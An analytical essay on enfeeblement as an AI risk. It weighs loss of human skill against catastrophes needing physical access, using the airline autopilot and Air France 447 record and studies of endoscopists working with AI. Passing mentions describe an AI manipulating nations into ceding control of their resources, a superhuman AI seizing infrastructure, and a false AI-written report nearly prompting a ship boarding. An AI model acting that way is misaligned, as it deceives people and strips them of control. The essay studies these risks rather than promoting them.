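# Enfeeblement as an AI Risk: Loss of Human Thinking Skills Compared with Catastrophes That Need Physical Access

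## The two claims and what each would have to show

In writing on AI risk, enfeeblement means people's gradual loss of skills, judgement and the ability to run their own affairs through reliance on AI. Unlike most dangers in that literature, it can begin without an attacker or a malfunction. People hand over a task because a machine does it well, then hand over another, and slowly lose the ability to do those tasks unaided. For years researchers discussed this as one hazard among many. Some now rank it above the better-known risks of AI-made pathogens and seized power plants, arguing that those would still need people, materials and equipment in the physical world.

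Samuele Vinanzi made that comparison to the Daily Mail in early autumn 2026, and news outlets in several countries carried his remarks. He is a senior lecturer in cognitive robotics, which combines robotics and AI with psychology, and Sheffield Hallam University's *In Robots We Trust* (2025) announced his popular book of the same name. TSN's Russian-language *ИИ может уничтожить человечество не так, как в «Терминаторе»* reports his objection that the dramatic scenarios overlook how much any action in the real world still depends on people, materials and infrastructure. Making a deadly virus, for example, takes laboratory work and trained people to handle the equipment. Новини.LIVE's *Не роботи й не ядерна зброя* adds his point that the best-protected systems at nuclear plants often have no physical connection to the outside internet, a separation called an air gap. He worries more that many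 small decisions to delegate to AI could add up, leaving a population that struggles to think without it and is less able to understand, check and override the systems it depends on. He cited as an example a recent episode in which a false AI-written report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese-flagged ship.

Accounts of the interview differ on how far Vinanzi goes. According to TSN and iProfesional's *¿Qué es el debilitamiento?*, he dismisses all the apocalyptic scenarios as unrealistic. In Newmoney's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he says only that AI takeovers of power grids and nuclear facilities are not the most realistic threats. To support the outright dismissal, he would have to show that physical obstacles would stop any AI likely to exist. The milder claim requires comparing two probabilities, and it could be correct even if both dangers were serious. Vinanzi is a roboticist who studies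 trust between people and machines, so his expertise bears more on overreliance than on the obstacles in a virology laboratory or a reactor control room, which are a matter for virologists and plant engineers.

### An old worry with a recent name

In E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground cells, where a vast Machine supplies their food, air and conversation. None of them understands the whole Machine. When it starts to fail, they tolerate the faults at first, then die with it because nobody knows how to repair it. Later writers made the same prediction about computers. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects several of their warnings, including the question of whether human minds will degenerate from disuse as machines take over routine mental work and then less routine work. Another passage in the collection describes people gradually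 becoming so dependent on machines that they would have no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions, even though people never handed over power and the machines never seized it.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this danger enfeeblement. As *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) summarises him, people would gradually lose the knowledge and know-how needed to maintain their own civilisation, and would become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". The passengers would be comfortable, but they could not steer the ship or repair its engines if they stopped.

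*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) includes enfeeblement in a formal scheme of extinction risks. The top tier of the scheme is the deployment of an AI technology that changes the Earth at least as much as humanity has, that no group of humans could stop, and that leaves conditions in which humans cannot survive. Below it are social conditions that make such events more likely. One of these, "Type 2c", is human enfeeblement, in which people become "physically or mentally weaker as a result of assistance or interference from AI systems". If individuals and institutions make worse decisions, they may mishandle dangerous technologies inherited from earlier generations. Critch and Krueger think this might raise the chance of uncoordinated AI development, of failure to recognise that a system is unstoppable or unsurvivable, and of accidental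 or unauthorised release. It might also raise the chance of disasters with technologies other than AI. They leave the deliberate release of a deadly system off this list, which makes sense, since weaker judgement makes people worse at catching errors but not more malicious.

On this account, enfeeblement makes the physical catastrophes more likely. It kills nobody by itself, and it does not compete with them as the most realistic danger. ARCHES includes a case in which an AI already in use becomes unsurvivable without any change to the AI, because humanity has become less able to control or withstand it. Critch and Krueger's example of a cause is a war that destroys resources or coordination, but a wide enough loss of skill could plausibly have the same effect.

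As a remedy, they proposed that societies agree on metrics for attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and interpersonal skills, and maintain those for physical health, so that somebody would notice a widespread decline. They also warned that most research on the effects of internet and media technology was observational. Such studies can show that heavy users score lower on a test, but they cannot easily establish whether the tool lowered the scores or whether low scorers use the tool more often. The proposal also has a gap, because national averages in numeracy would reveal very little about whether the few people who run an electricity grid could still do so by hand.

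More recent surveys of AI risk classify enfeeblement differently. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that merges many earlier lists, has no heading for it in the domain of human-computer interaction but covers similar concerns there under overreliance and loss of human agency. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, put it among systemic risks, which arise from the way a society adopts AI and do not require any single system to behave badly. They also describe a feedback loop in which people rely on AI more as their abilities shrink, and may lose the ability to recognise when its advice is inappropriate. They suggest that recovery could become practically impossible beyond some threshold, but they do not estimate where that threshold lies, and their case for cognitive decline relies on an analogy with satellite navigation. A related idea, gradual disempowerment, concerns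 the incremental loss of human influence over institutions as AI replaces human participation in them. It reached a wide audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* in October 2026.

### From saved effort to catastrophe

People use everyday tools such as shopping lists and calculators to save mental effort, a habit psychologists call cognitive offloading. According to РБК-Україна's *ШІ краде здатність думати самостійно*, Addy Osmani, an engineer who works on a coding tool at the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes this habit from two less careful ways of using AI. A person who offloads routine work still controls the result, while a person who defers uses the AI's output in the next task without analysing it. Osmani calls blind trust in the output cognitive surrender, a term that recent experimental work uses for adopting an AI's answer with little or no checking.

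Automation bias and deskilling are easy to confuse. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person already had, through lack of practice. A fully skilled professional can show automation bias on the first day with a new system, so a wrong decision made on a machine's advice is not by itself evidence that anyone's skill has declined.

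For offloading to end in catastrophe, four things have to happen in order:

1. People practise a task less because AI does it for them.
2. Their skill falls, and it does not easily return.
3. The loss reaches the people who check and run critical systems.
4. A failure follows that those people cannot correct.

The claim that people practise less is the easiest of these to believe, but heavy use of AI does not establish it. A programmer who delegates routine code may spend the freed hours on harder problems and practise more than before. A study would have to measure how often people still do the task themselves.

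To show a loss of skill, researchers have to take the tool away and test people without it, because performance with AI at hand doesn't measure that loss. They can test the same people before and after a period of reliance, or randomly assign some people to use the tool and compare them with the rest. They also have to test whether the skill comes back, and how quickly. A week in a simulator may restore some skills, but one that died out when its last teachers retired may take a generation to rebuild. Young people who never acquired a skill are a separate case, since they have nothing to recover. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) contrasts the usual focus on physical threats with a slow and irrevocable decline of human autonomy. It argues that critical thinking, decision-making and even social care are not innate and fixed. If that is correct, people can lose these abilities, but they can also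 in principle relearn them, so the claim that the decline is irrevocable needs separate support.

The loss must also reach the small group of operators, inspectors, engineers, doctors and officers whose skills help prevent catastrophes. Most people cannot run a power station today, and civilisation does not suffer for it. Licensing and compulsory practice may protect many in this smaller group from a decline in the general population, but their employers have strong reasons to give them capable automation. TSN lists fraud detection, health data, the allocation of police resources and vehicle control among the tasks that organisations already entrust to AI. We can therefore learn little about this step from evidence about the general public or students.

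The final step requires a failure that nobody can correct. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how this could happen. An organisation keeps its legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, but finds it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The paper proposes testing whether people can reverse the delegation in practice, regardless of any formal right to withdraw. It says that independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested changeover procedures would make interruption less disruptive. The failure must also be very large. An airliner that crashes because its crew could not fly by hand is a disaster for everyone aboard, but investigators study the crash and other crews retrain. A catastrophe would require the same weakness in a great many places at once, or in one place from which an error spreads very far.

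Since every step depends on the ones before it, the probability of the whole sequence is a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(practice falls) × P(skill is lost, given less practice) × P(the loss reaches critical posts, given lost skill) × P(an uncorrectable failure on a catastrophic scale, given all of these)

If each of the four factors were 50 per cent, their product would be about 6 per cent. If each were 80 per cent, it would be about 41 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that a scenario can be less likely than not even when every step seems likely.

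### What a physical attack needs

Vinanzi's objection to the dramatic scenarios has a similar structure. A plan to cause mass death needs knowledge, materials, skilled people and scale. For a pathogen, knowledge means knowing which organism to make and how to make it. The materials include biological samples, reagents and laboratory equipment. Skilled people have tacit knowledge, which they gain by practice and which written instructions do not fully convey, such as noticing that a culture looks wrong before any instrument detects it. Scale means producing enough of the agent, keeping it viable and getting it to a large number of people. An attack on a nuclear plant has similar requirements: an understanding of the control systems, the right equipment, a way across the air gap (often somebody on site), and damage that reaches well beyond the site.

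AI mainly supplies the knowledge. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the gain in success or speed that AI gives someone over the tools they already had. If the uplift is limited to knowledge, the other three requirements are as hard to meet as before, and the plan fails if any one of them is missing.

Whether the need for physical access limits the risk of catastrophe is an empirical question, and there are several ways it might not. An AI that answers questions step by step at the laboratory bench might make inexperienced people more competent. Robots might take over some of the handling. Dependence on people is an obstacle only if they refuse to help, and they can be hired, deceived or won over. Critch and Krueger list the ability to manipulate whole nations into ceding control of their resources as one of the capacities that could make an AI unstoppable. Grey and Segerie hold that AI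 could let a single motivated person do what previously took teams of experts and significant resources, which is close to the opposite of Vinanzi's view. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, told the Daily Mail that a superhuman AI built deep into the economy could gain power over infrastructure without human involvement.

Vinanzi's comparison also mixes two time frames. In TSN's account, the point about laboratory work concerns present-day software, while his warning about enfeeblement concerns what small decisions could do over time. A fair comparison would consider both dangers over the same period. Any period long enough for a population to forget how to think unaided is also long enough for laboratory automation to improve a great deal.

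The two chains differ in a way that partly favours Vinanzi. A pathogen plot has to get past people who are trying to stop it, while enfeeblement needs no plot and may never alarm anyone, because each act of delegation looks sensible at the time. But the two dangers are connected. Guards, inspectors and plant operators form a good part of the physical barrier he relies on, and his other claim puts their skills in doubt.

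### Two senses of "existential"

Writers on enfeeblement often call it an existential risk, but they do not all mean the same thing. In philosophy, "existential" concerns what makes a human life worth living. Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, argued in 2023 that AI is an existential threat in that sense because it could wear down abilities that people regard as part of being human, especially the ability to make judgements, without killing anyone. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* goes further and finds even Russell's account too narrow. It argues that the deepest loss would be of care, which it defines as a set of skills that people can cultivate for finding what matters to them, committing to it and coordinating around it. Grey and Segerie describe "ikigai risks", after the Japanese word for a purpose in life, in which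 people are safe and materially comfortable but without purpose because machines outdo them at every activity that used to give their lives meaning.

Research on catastrophic risk defines "catastrophic" more narrowly. Grey and Segerie reserve the word for harms that reach roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, and use "existential" for those from which humanity could never recover its full potential. For comparing enfeeblement with pathogens and seized power plants, a catastrophe is best defined as death or destruction on a very large scale, or a lasting loss of humanity's control over its future. If people were content but had largely given up reasoning for themselves, that would be a terrible loss by Eisikovits's standard, but it would meet this definition only if they could not take back control when they wanted to, or if something then went wrong that killed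 vast numbers of people. Critch and Krueger use a still narrower definition that excludes futures in which humans survive without flourishing, partly to avoid debating which futures count as suboptimal.

How much a finding matters depends on which meaning of enfeeblement is used. Suppose that students who have used a chatbot for a year write and reason worse without it. Eisikovits would already count this as the harm, but someone worried about catastrophe would count it only as evidence of lost skill. They would still need evidence that people without the skill will hold critical posts and that a failure will occur which no one can correct. It is misleading to compare everyday enfeeblement, which may well be common, with the most extreme physical attacks, which are rare by definition. If Vinanzi's ranking is read as a claim about catastrophe, it requires extreme enfeeblement to be more likely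 than an extreme physical attack.

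## Airline pilots and the autopilot

Airline pilots have worked with capable automation for longer than almost any other group of experts. On a modern airliner, the autopilot moves the controls, the autothrottle sets the power, and a flight management computer follows a route that the crew entered before departure. The pilots supervise and take over if something fails. Their failures can lead to catastrophe, and investigators usually reconstruct what happened second by second.

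### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this arrangement is harder on the human than it looks. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the rest, which mostly means stepping in when something abnormal happens. Operators then need manual skill to steady the process and mental skill to work out what has gone wrong, but automation has taken away the daily work that kept both skills in practice.

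Manual control skills deteriorate without use, especially the ability to judge the size and timing of each correction. A formerly experienced operator may therefore handle the controls like a beginner, overshooting and then waiting to see what happens. The operator may also be unable to tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from clumsy handling. When the operator has to take over, something has already gone wrong, so the job requires more skill than usual.

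Mental skills also depend on practice. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the results. They also need an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that picture. Even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to detect problems, and someone still has to notice if the alarm fails.

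Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience.

She recommended that a process shut down automatically if it is easy to stop. If it is not, as with an aircraft in flight, operators should control it by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Her final irony was that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely need to intervene. She supported her argument with scattered studies and did not measure how much skill any group of operators had lost.

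### Taking the automation away

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published an experiment in which they trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots kept their well-learned hand-eye skills but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

Airline pilots are in a different position, because they fly all the time and could maintain their mental skills by following what the computer does. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilots flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (the climb away from an airport when a crew abandons a landing) with different amounts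 of automation. In one condition they flew by hand but followed a flight director, a display that shows which control inputs to make, and in another they had only the basic instruments. They also had to navigate by radio beacon without the flight management computer. A copilot working with the researchers did routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

The pilots' own answers support the claim that practice had fallen. All 16 said they had trained extensively on basic instruments early in their careers, but only two said that they at least sometimes still practised with all the automation off. None practised navigating by beacon. Casner and colleagues counted an error when a pilot strayed by more than a set margin, such as 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude. Some of their counts were:

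| Task without the automation | Errors |
|---|---|
| Holding course on arrival, by hand on basic instruments | 1 of 48 assignments |
| Holding speed on arrival, by hand on basic instruments | 7 of 48 assignments |
| Holding altitude on arrival, by hand on basic instruments | 5 of 48 assignments |
| Tuning a radio beacon | 1 of 16 pilots |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Identifying the point for a missed approach | 7 of 16 pilots |
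| Flying the published missed-approach heading | 6 of 16 pilots |

The pilots' hand flying was rusty but largely intact. It was weakest in the missed approach, the busiest phase, where they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two hand-flown conditions. Navigation was worse, and only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error. The pilots could still work the beacon equipment, but their more serious mistakes came from failing to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

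The researchers then secretly disabled the cockpit's failure alerts and gave the pilots false instrument readings. Almost all the pilots said that something was odd, but many did not investigate further. Twelve of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit were correct. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 flew on until the stall warning went off, and half the group triggered it at least four times before resolving the problem.

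About every two minutes, an experimenter also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20 per cent of the time with the flight management computer on, compared with 5 per cent when they navigated by beacon. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for roughly 30 per cent of the variation). Casner and colleagues took this as a sign that pilots who stop following the computer lose the skills it has taken over. That is plausible, but a correlation among 16 volunteers could equally mean that some pilots are less attentive whatever they are doing. The study also had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation. It therefore can't establish how good the pilots used to be, although it does show that experienced pilots are weak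 at tasks they no longer practise.

### The loss of Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The fullest account is the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French civil aviation safety investigation authority. It draws on the flight recorders, which searchers recovered from the seabed 23 months after the crash.

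The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at about 35,000 feet, with two copilots in the cockpit while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed, and the speed readings became inconsistent. The autopilot and autothrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

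The copilot in the right-hand seat took the controls and pulled the nose up while making large side-to-side corrections. The stall warning sounded briefly. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, his colleague called out that they had lost the speeds, but neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The aircraft climbed steeply and slowed. His colleague asked him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb.

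Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began again and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot selected full thrust and kept pulling up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall. When the captain came back, a little over a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up.

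By then the design of the stall warning was making matters worse. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers rejected the data on the angle of the airflow, and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, which was the right response, could therefore set it off again. At least twice, the pilot seems to have reacted to the warning's return by pulling up, and the warning stopped. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. In the original fault, the left-hand display had shown a false speed for only 29 seconds, and the right-hand one for about a minute at most. BEA concluded that the crew never understood that they were stalling.

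### Deskilling and its rivals

Some of BEA's evidence fits a deskilling explanation well. Regulators and manufacturers had assumed that pilots would still recognise an approaching stall years after basic training, although they would hardly ever meet one. BEA found no convincing sign that airline training in general built or maintained that skill. An internal Air France safety review had described the flying of some long-haul and newly trained pilots as poor and reported a "notable loss of good sense and general aeronautical knowledge". Long-haul work gives pilots little to do by hand. In the six months before the crash, the pilot at the controls had flown 368 hours and made 16 landings.

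But deskilling means losing a skill one once had, and BEA's more specific finding was that neither copilot had ever practised manual handling or the procedure for unreliable airspeed in flight at high altitude. They had done their stall exercises in a simulator at around 10,000 feet, where they knew the warning was coming. At cruising altitude the margin before a stall is much smaller. The pilot at the controls had also spent his whole airline career on highly automated Airbus aircraft. He resembles the later operators Bainbridge described, who never ran the plant by hand, more than a veteran whose skills have faded.

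Surprise is a strong alternative explanation, and the BEA gave it a major role. The autopilot disconnected without warning, at night and in turbulence, and the crew's teamwork broke down within a minute. Startled people can fail at things they know how to do. But surprise and lack of practice are hard to separate, because a situation is less startling to a pilot who has handled it often.

Even a well-practised crew would have had trouble with the displays. The computers had detected the conflicting speeds, but they showed only a rapid series of messages about the consequences. The flight director's bars disappeared and came back several times, at times directing the pilot to raise the nose. Another alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, and the cockpit had no direct display of the angle of the airflow. The captain's departure added to the difficulty, because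 he did not clearly name a deputy and the copilot who took that role by default had less than half the other copilot's flying experience.

BEA's review of earlier incidents is evidence against blaming the crash on two unusually weak pilots. Other crews who lost their airspeed readings also failed to apply the procedure and took stall warnings for false alarms. But their aircraft did not depart significantly from the flight path, so the displays cannot be the whole explanation. In Casner's simulator, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning. They averaged six times the flying hours of the man at the controls of Flight 447 and knew they were in an experiment, but their reaction suggests that pilots can retain the basic response throughout a career of automated flying.

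The most plausible explanation is that automation had kept these pilots from gaining experience in one kind of flying, training had not supplied that experience, and the displays were confusing at the worst moment. It is impossible to know whether their skill had also declined, because nobody had measured it beforehand. Researchers have since taken such baseline measurements for some doctors who use AI.

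The French courts have also disagreed about responsibility. *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* (Bir, 2026) reports that a court acquitted both companies in April 2023 while recognising their civil liability. In November 2025 prosecutors asked the appeal court to convict them, and it did so on 21 May 2026. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) quotes the presiding judge, who criticised the lower court for ignoring the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. The companies blame pilot error and said they would appeal. According to dpa-AFX's *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026), prosecutors argued that Airbus underestimated the fault and told airlines too little about handling it, and that Air France failed to train its crews adequately. A verdict on liability cannot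 measure anyone's flying skill, but inadequate training was central to the prosecutors' case.

### Fewer accidents, and less practice

Fatal accidents per flight have become far rarer since the 1970s, as cockpits became more automated. Not all of this improvement is due to automation, because engines, weather radar, ground-proximity warnings, crew training and accident investigation improved too. But if pilots' loss of skill had outweighed all of these gains, the accident rate would have risen.

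A falling accident rate is nevertheless compatible with falling skill. Roughly speaking:

accidents per flight = emergencies per flight × P(the crew fails, given an emergency)

In a hypothetical example, automation cuts emergencies from 100 per million flights to 10, but lack of practice doubles the crew's chance of mishandling one from 5 to 10 per cent. Accidents still fall from five per million flights to one. The safety record therefore can't show whether crews have kept their skills, and an airline might reasonably accept some loss of skill in return for fewer emergencies.

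### Practice as a remedy

Aviation had rules about practice long before Flight 447. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots in the United States can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone under visual rules, but only six months under the more mentally demanding instrument rules. These limits restrict pilots who have stopped flying, but not those who fly every week while the computer navigates. One of the Flight 447 copilots had flown the outward leg to Rio partly to keep his qualification current.

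After the crash, Air France gave its crews an extra simulator session that covered high-altitude flight without the normal protections, the approach to a stall, and landing without airspeed readings. Airbus recommended that pilots practice flying by hand at high altitude. BEA urged the European regulator to require regular stall-recovery exercises, including at high altitude, and to build surprise into training. In the United States, a Federal Aviation Administration rule adopted in 2013 has required airlines since March 2019 to train pilots to recover from full stalls and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings.

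Practice is sensible, but it does not automatically restore the intended skill. In Casner's study, pilots who said their airline training included puzzling instrument readings did no better with the false instruments than those who said it did not. Casner and colleagues suspected that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures. Flight 447 is consistent with this. Both copilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months, but it included none of the error messages that filled their screens over the Atlantic, and they did not recognise the problem when it occurred. Some everyday practice may also be too easy. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, which probably does not keep their instrument scanning sharp.

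Casner and colleagues proposed that pilots practice the mental tasks more often, possibly on inexpensive computer simulators. They also suggested training pilots to monitor the automation more actively, but doubted whether people can get much better at watching a system that seldom fails. Their experiment remains a standard reference, and researchers writing about pilots' skills in 2025 still cited it as recent evidence. The case for particular forms of practice therefore rests on fairly little testing of airline crews without their automation.

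Inspections can also miss weak skills. French authorities carried out about 80 inspections a year at Air France, against some 350,000 flights, and crews generally knew how to behave when an inspector was present. The inspections before the crash did not reveal the weaknesses that BEA later described. This is a problem for Critch and Krueger's proposal to track human abilities with agreed metrics. A useful metric would have to test people in situations they had not rehearsed, since even one of the most closely regulated professions can miss a gap in its own skills.

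### Why the damage stayed local

Aviation supports the four steps to catastrophe to different degrees. There is good evidence that practice declines and partial evidence that skill declines along with it, with stronger evidence for navigation and diagnosis than for handling the controls. Pilots clearly hold critical posts. Flight 447 ended in a failure that the crew could not correct, but it involved only one aircraft.

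Other A330s had similar probes, and other crews had similar gaps in their training. But ice blocked the probes of one aircraft at a time, and a crew that lost control could not pass its error on to the next flight, so airlines and regulators could learn from one failure before the next. Air France had begun replacing the older type of probe before the crash, and it finished doing so across its A330 and A340 fleet within ten days afterward. Investigators could study the crash, and the industry could retrain pilots because it still had simulators, instructors and pilots who knew how to fly by hand. Nobody has shown, though, how fully retraining restores the mental skills that Casner found lacking.

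A crew in mid-ocean cannot stop to think, but a regulator can ground a fleet while engineers look for a fault. For processes without such an option, Bainbridge concluded that nobody should build a system if its failure would have unacceptable consequences, happen too fast for people to handle, and have no reliable automatic response. For airline deskilling to cause a catastrophe in the sense used here, a fault would have to strike a very large number of aircraft within hours, before anyone could order them to land, and most of their crews would have to fail in the same way.

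## Endoscopists and radiologists working with AI

Researchers had no earlier scores for Casner's pilots or for the crew of Flight 447. Hospitals do keep such scores for endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. In a colonoscopy, the endoscopist pushes the tube to the far end of the large bowel and searches the lining while drawing it back. Some of the growths there, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and removing them early helps to prevent it. The usual measure of how well a doctor searches is the adenoma detection rate:

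adenoma detection rate = colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer ÷ all colonoscopies

Patients of doctors with higher adenoma detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate also depends on the patients, because adenomas are more common in men and older people. Several companies now sell AI systems that analyse live colonoscopy video and mark suspected growths on the screen.

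### A fall in unaided detection

Four Polish centres installed one of these systems in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) retrospectively compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the installation with those done without AI in the three months after it. It left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the system. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

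Before the installation, the doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 unaided examinations, or 28.4 per cent. Afterward they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true change could be small or very large. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved. It fell most, by about 12 points, at the centre that had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledged that this could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to drop at the next measurement even if nothing else has changed.

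Doctors did not find fewer of the more dangerous growths. They found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods, and cancer in six patients before the installation and eight after it. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest change, but they suggest that the doctors were mostly missing less advanced growths.

### Patients, workload and habits

On 1 January 2022, during the second period, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. This let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and their diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that a heavier schedule might have tired the doctors or left them less time. But their total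 workload may have grown less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies, because the study did not count the screening examinations that had stopped.

The change in patients is a more serious problem. People from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas than the earlier patients. Their median age was 59, compared with 62 before, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6 per cent of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8 per cent of younger ones. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were 60 or over, and AI exposure was still associated with about 31 per cent lower odds of finding an adenoma. They also noted that the second group included more men and more sedated patients, which should have raised the rate. But dividing patients into only two age groups is a crude adjustment, and the reason for the examination was missing from the records in more than a third of cases.

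Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thought that differences between the patients probably remained after the adjustment. She also found it unclear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the later patients to examinations without AI. Even if it had, randomisation would make the later AI and non-AI groups comparable only with each other, not with patients from before the installation. Zhou also noted that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can greatly affect how much they find.

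In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, which was better than their unaided rate at the time but lower than the 28.4 per cent they had achieved before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI had lowered the doctors' unaided performance, and that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors who were already affected. But fewer adenomas among the new patients would also have lowered both rates, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

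Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They still did nearly half their examinations without AI, so they had plenty of practice. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. The Polish researchers similarly suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off, and they told The Hospitalist that the results pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". They also cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less far across the screen when AI was on. A doctor who has learned to wait for the marker may miss growths when no marker will appear. Missed growths harm patients, but the habit might disappear much faster than a lost skill would return.

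In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called the change "skill reallocation". They wrote that doctors who trust AI to spot growths may focus more on exposing the whole lining and deciding how to handle what they find. This could be a sensible use of their time, as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI is missing or wrong. But Budzyń and colleagues did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else.

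Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real. They agreed with another correspondent that the effect might be larger for sessile serrated lesions, growths that are harder to see and that they had not counted in the detection rate.

### Later studies of unaided performance

Yuichi Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial that found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, they counted how often the doctor found at least one growth measuring 5 millimetres or more:

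| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. The rate after AI did not differ significantly from the rate before it in either group. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12) without adjustment for differences between patients. A modest loss is therefore still possible, but one as large as in Poland, where the unadjusted figure was 0.70, looks unlikely, allowing for the different measure. The results for the inexperienced doctors are less reassuring because these doctors had many months of additional practice by the final phase, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

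Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish effect might therefore fade once the doctors stop using AI, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of ability. Nobody has observed such a recovery, because the Norwegian researchers did not test their doctors without AI during the middle phase.

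A three-year study at one Japanese centre was also reassuring. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), Okumura and colleagues analysed more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies and found no decline in unaided detection. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved. The editorial wrongly contrasts this with a fall in Poland "especially among less experienced endoscopists", as the Polish study had no inexperienced doctors. The Japanese team included developers of the AI system, and three years is long enough for ordinary learning to offset some loss of skill.

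The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) drew a more worrying conclusion from the same Japanese data. Doctors found large adenomas more often in the examinations without AI, and invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter attributes this to AI distracting doctors with trivial growths. But the study did not randomly assign patients, so those examined without AI may already have been sicker.

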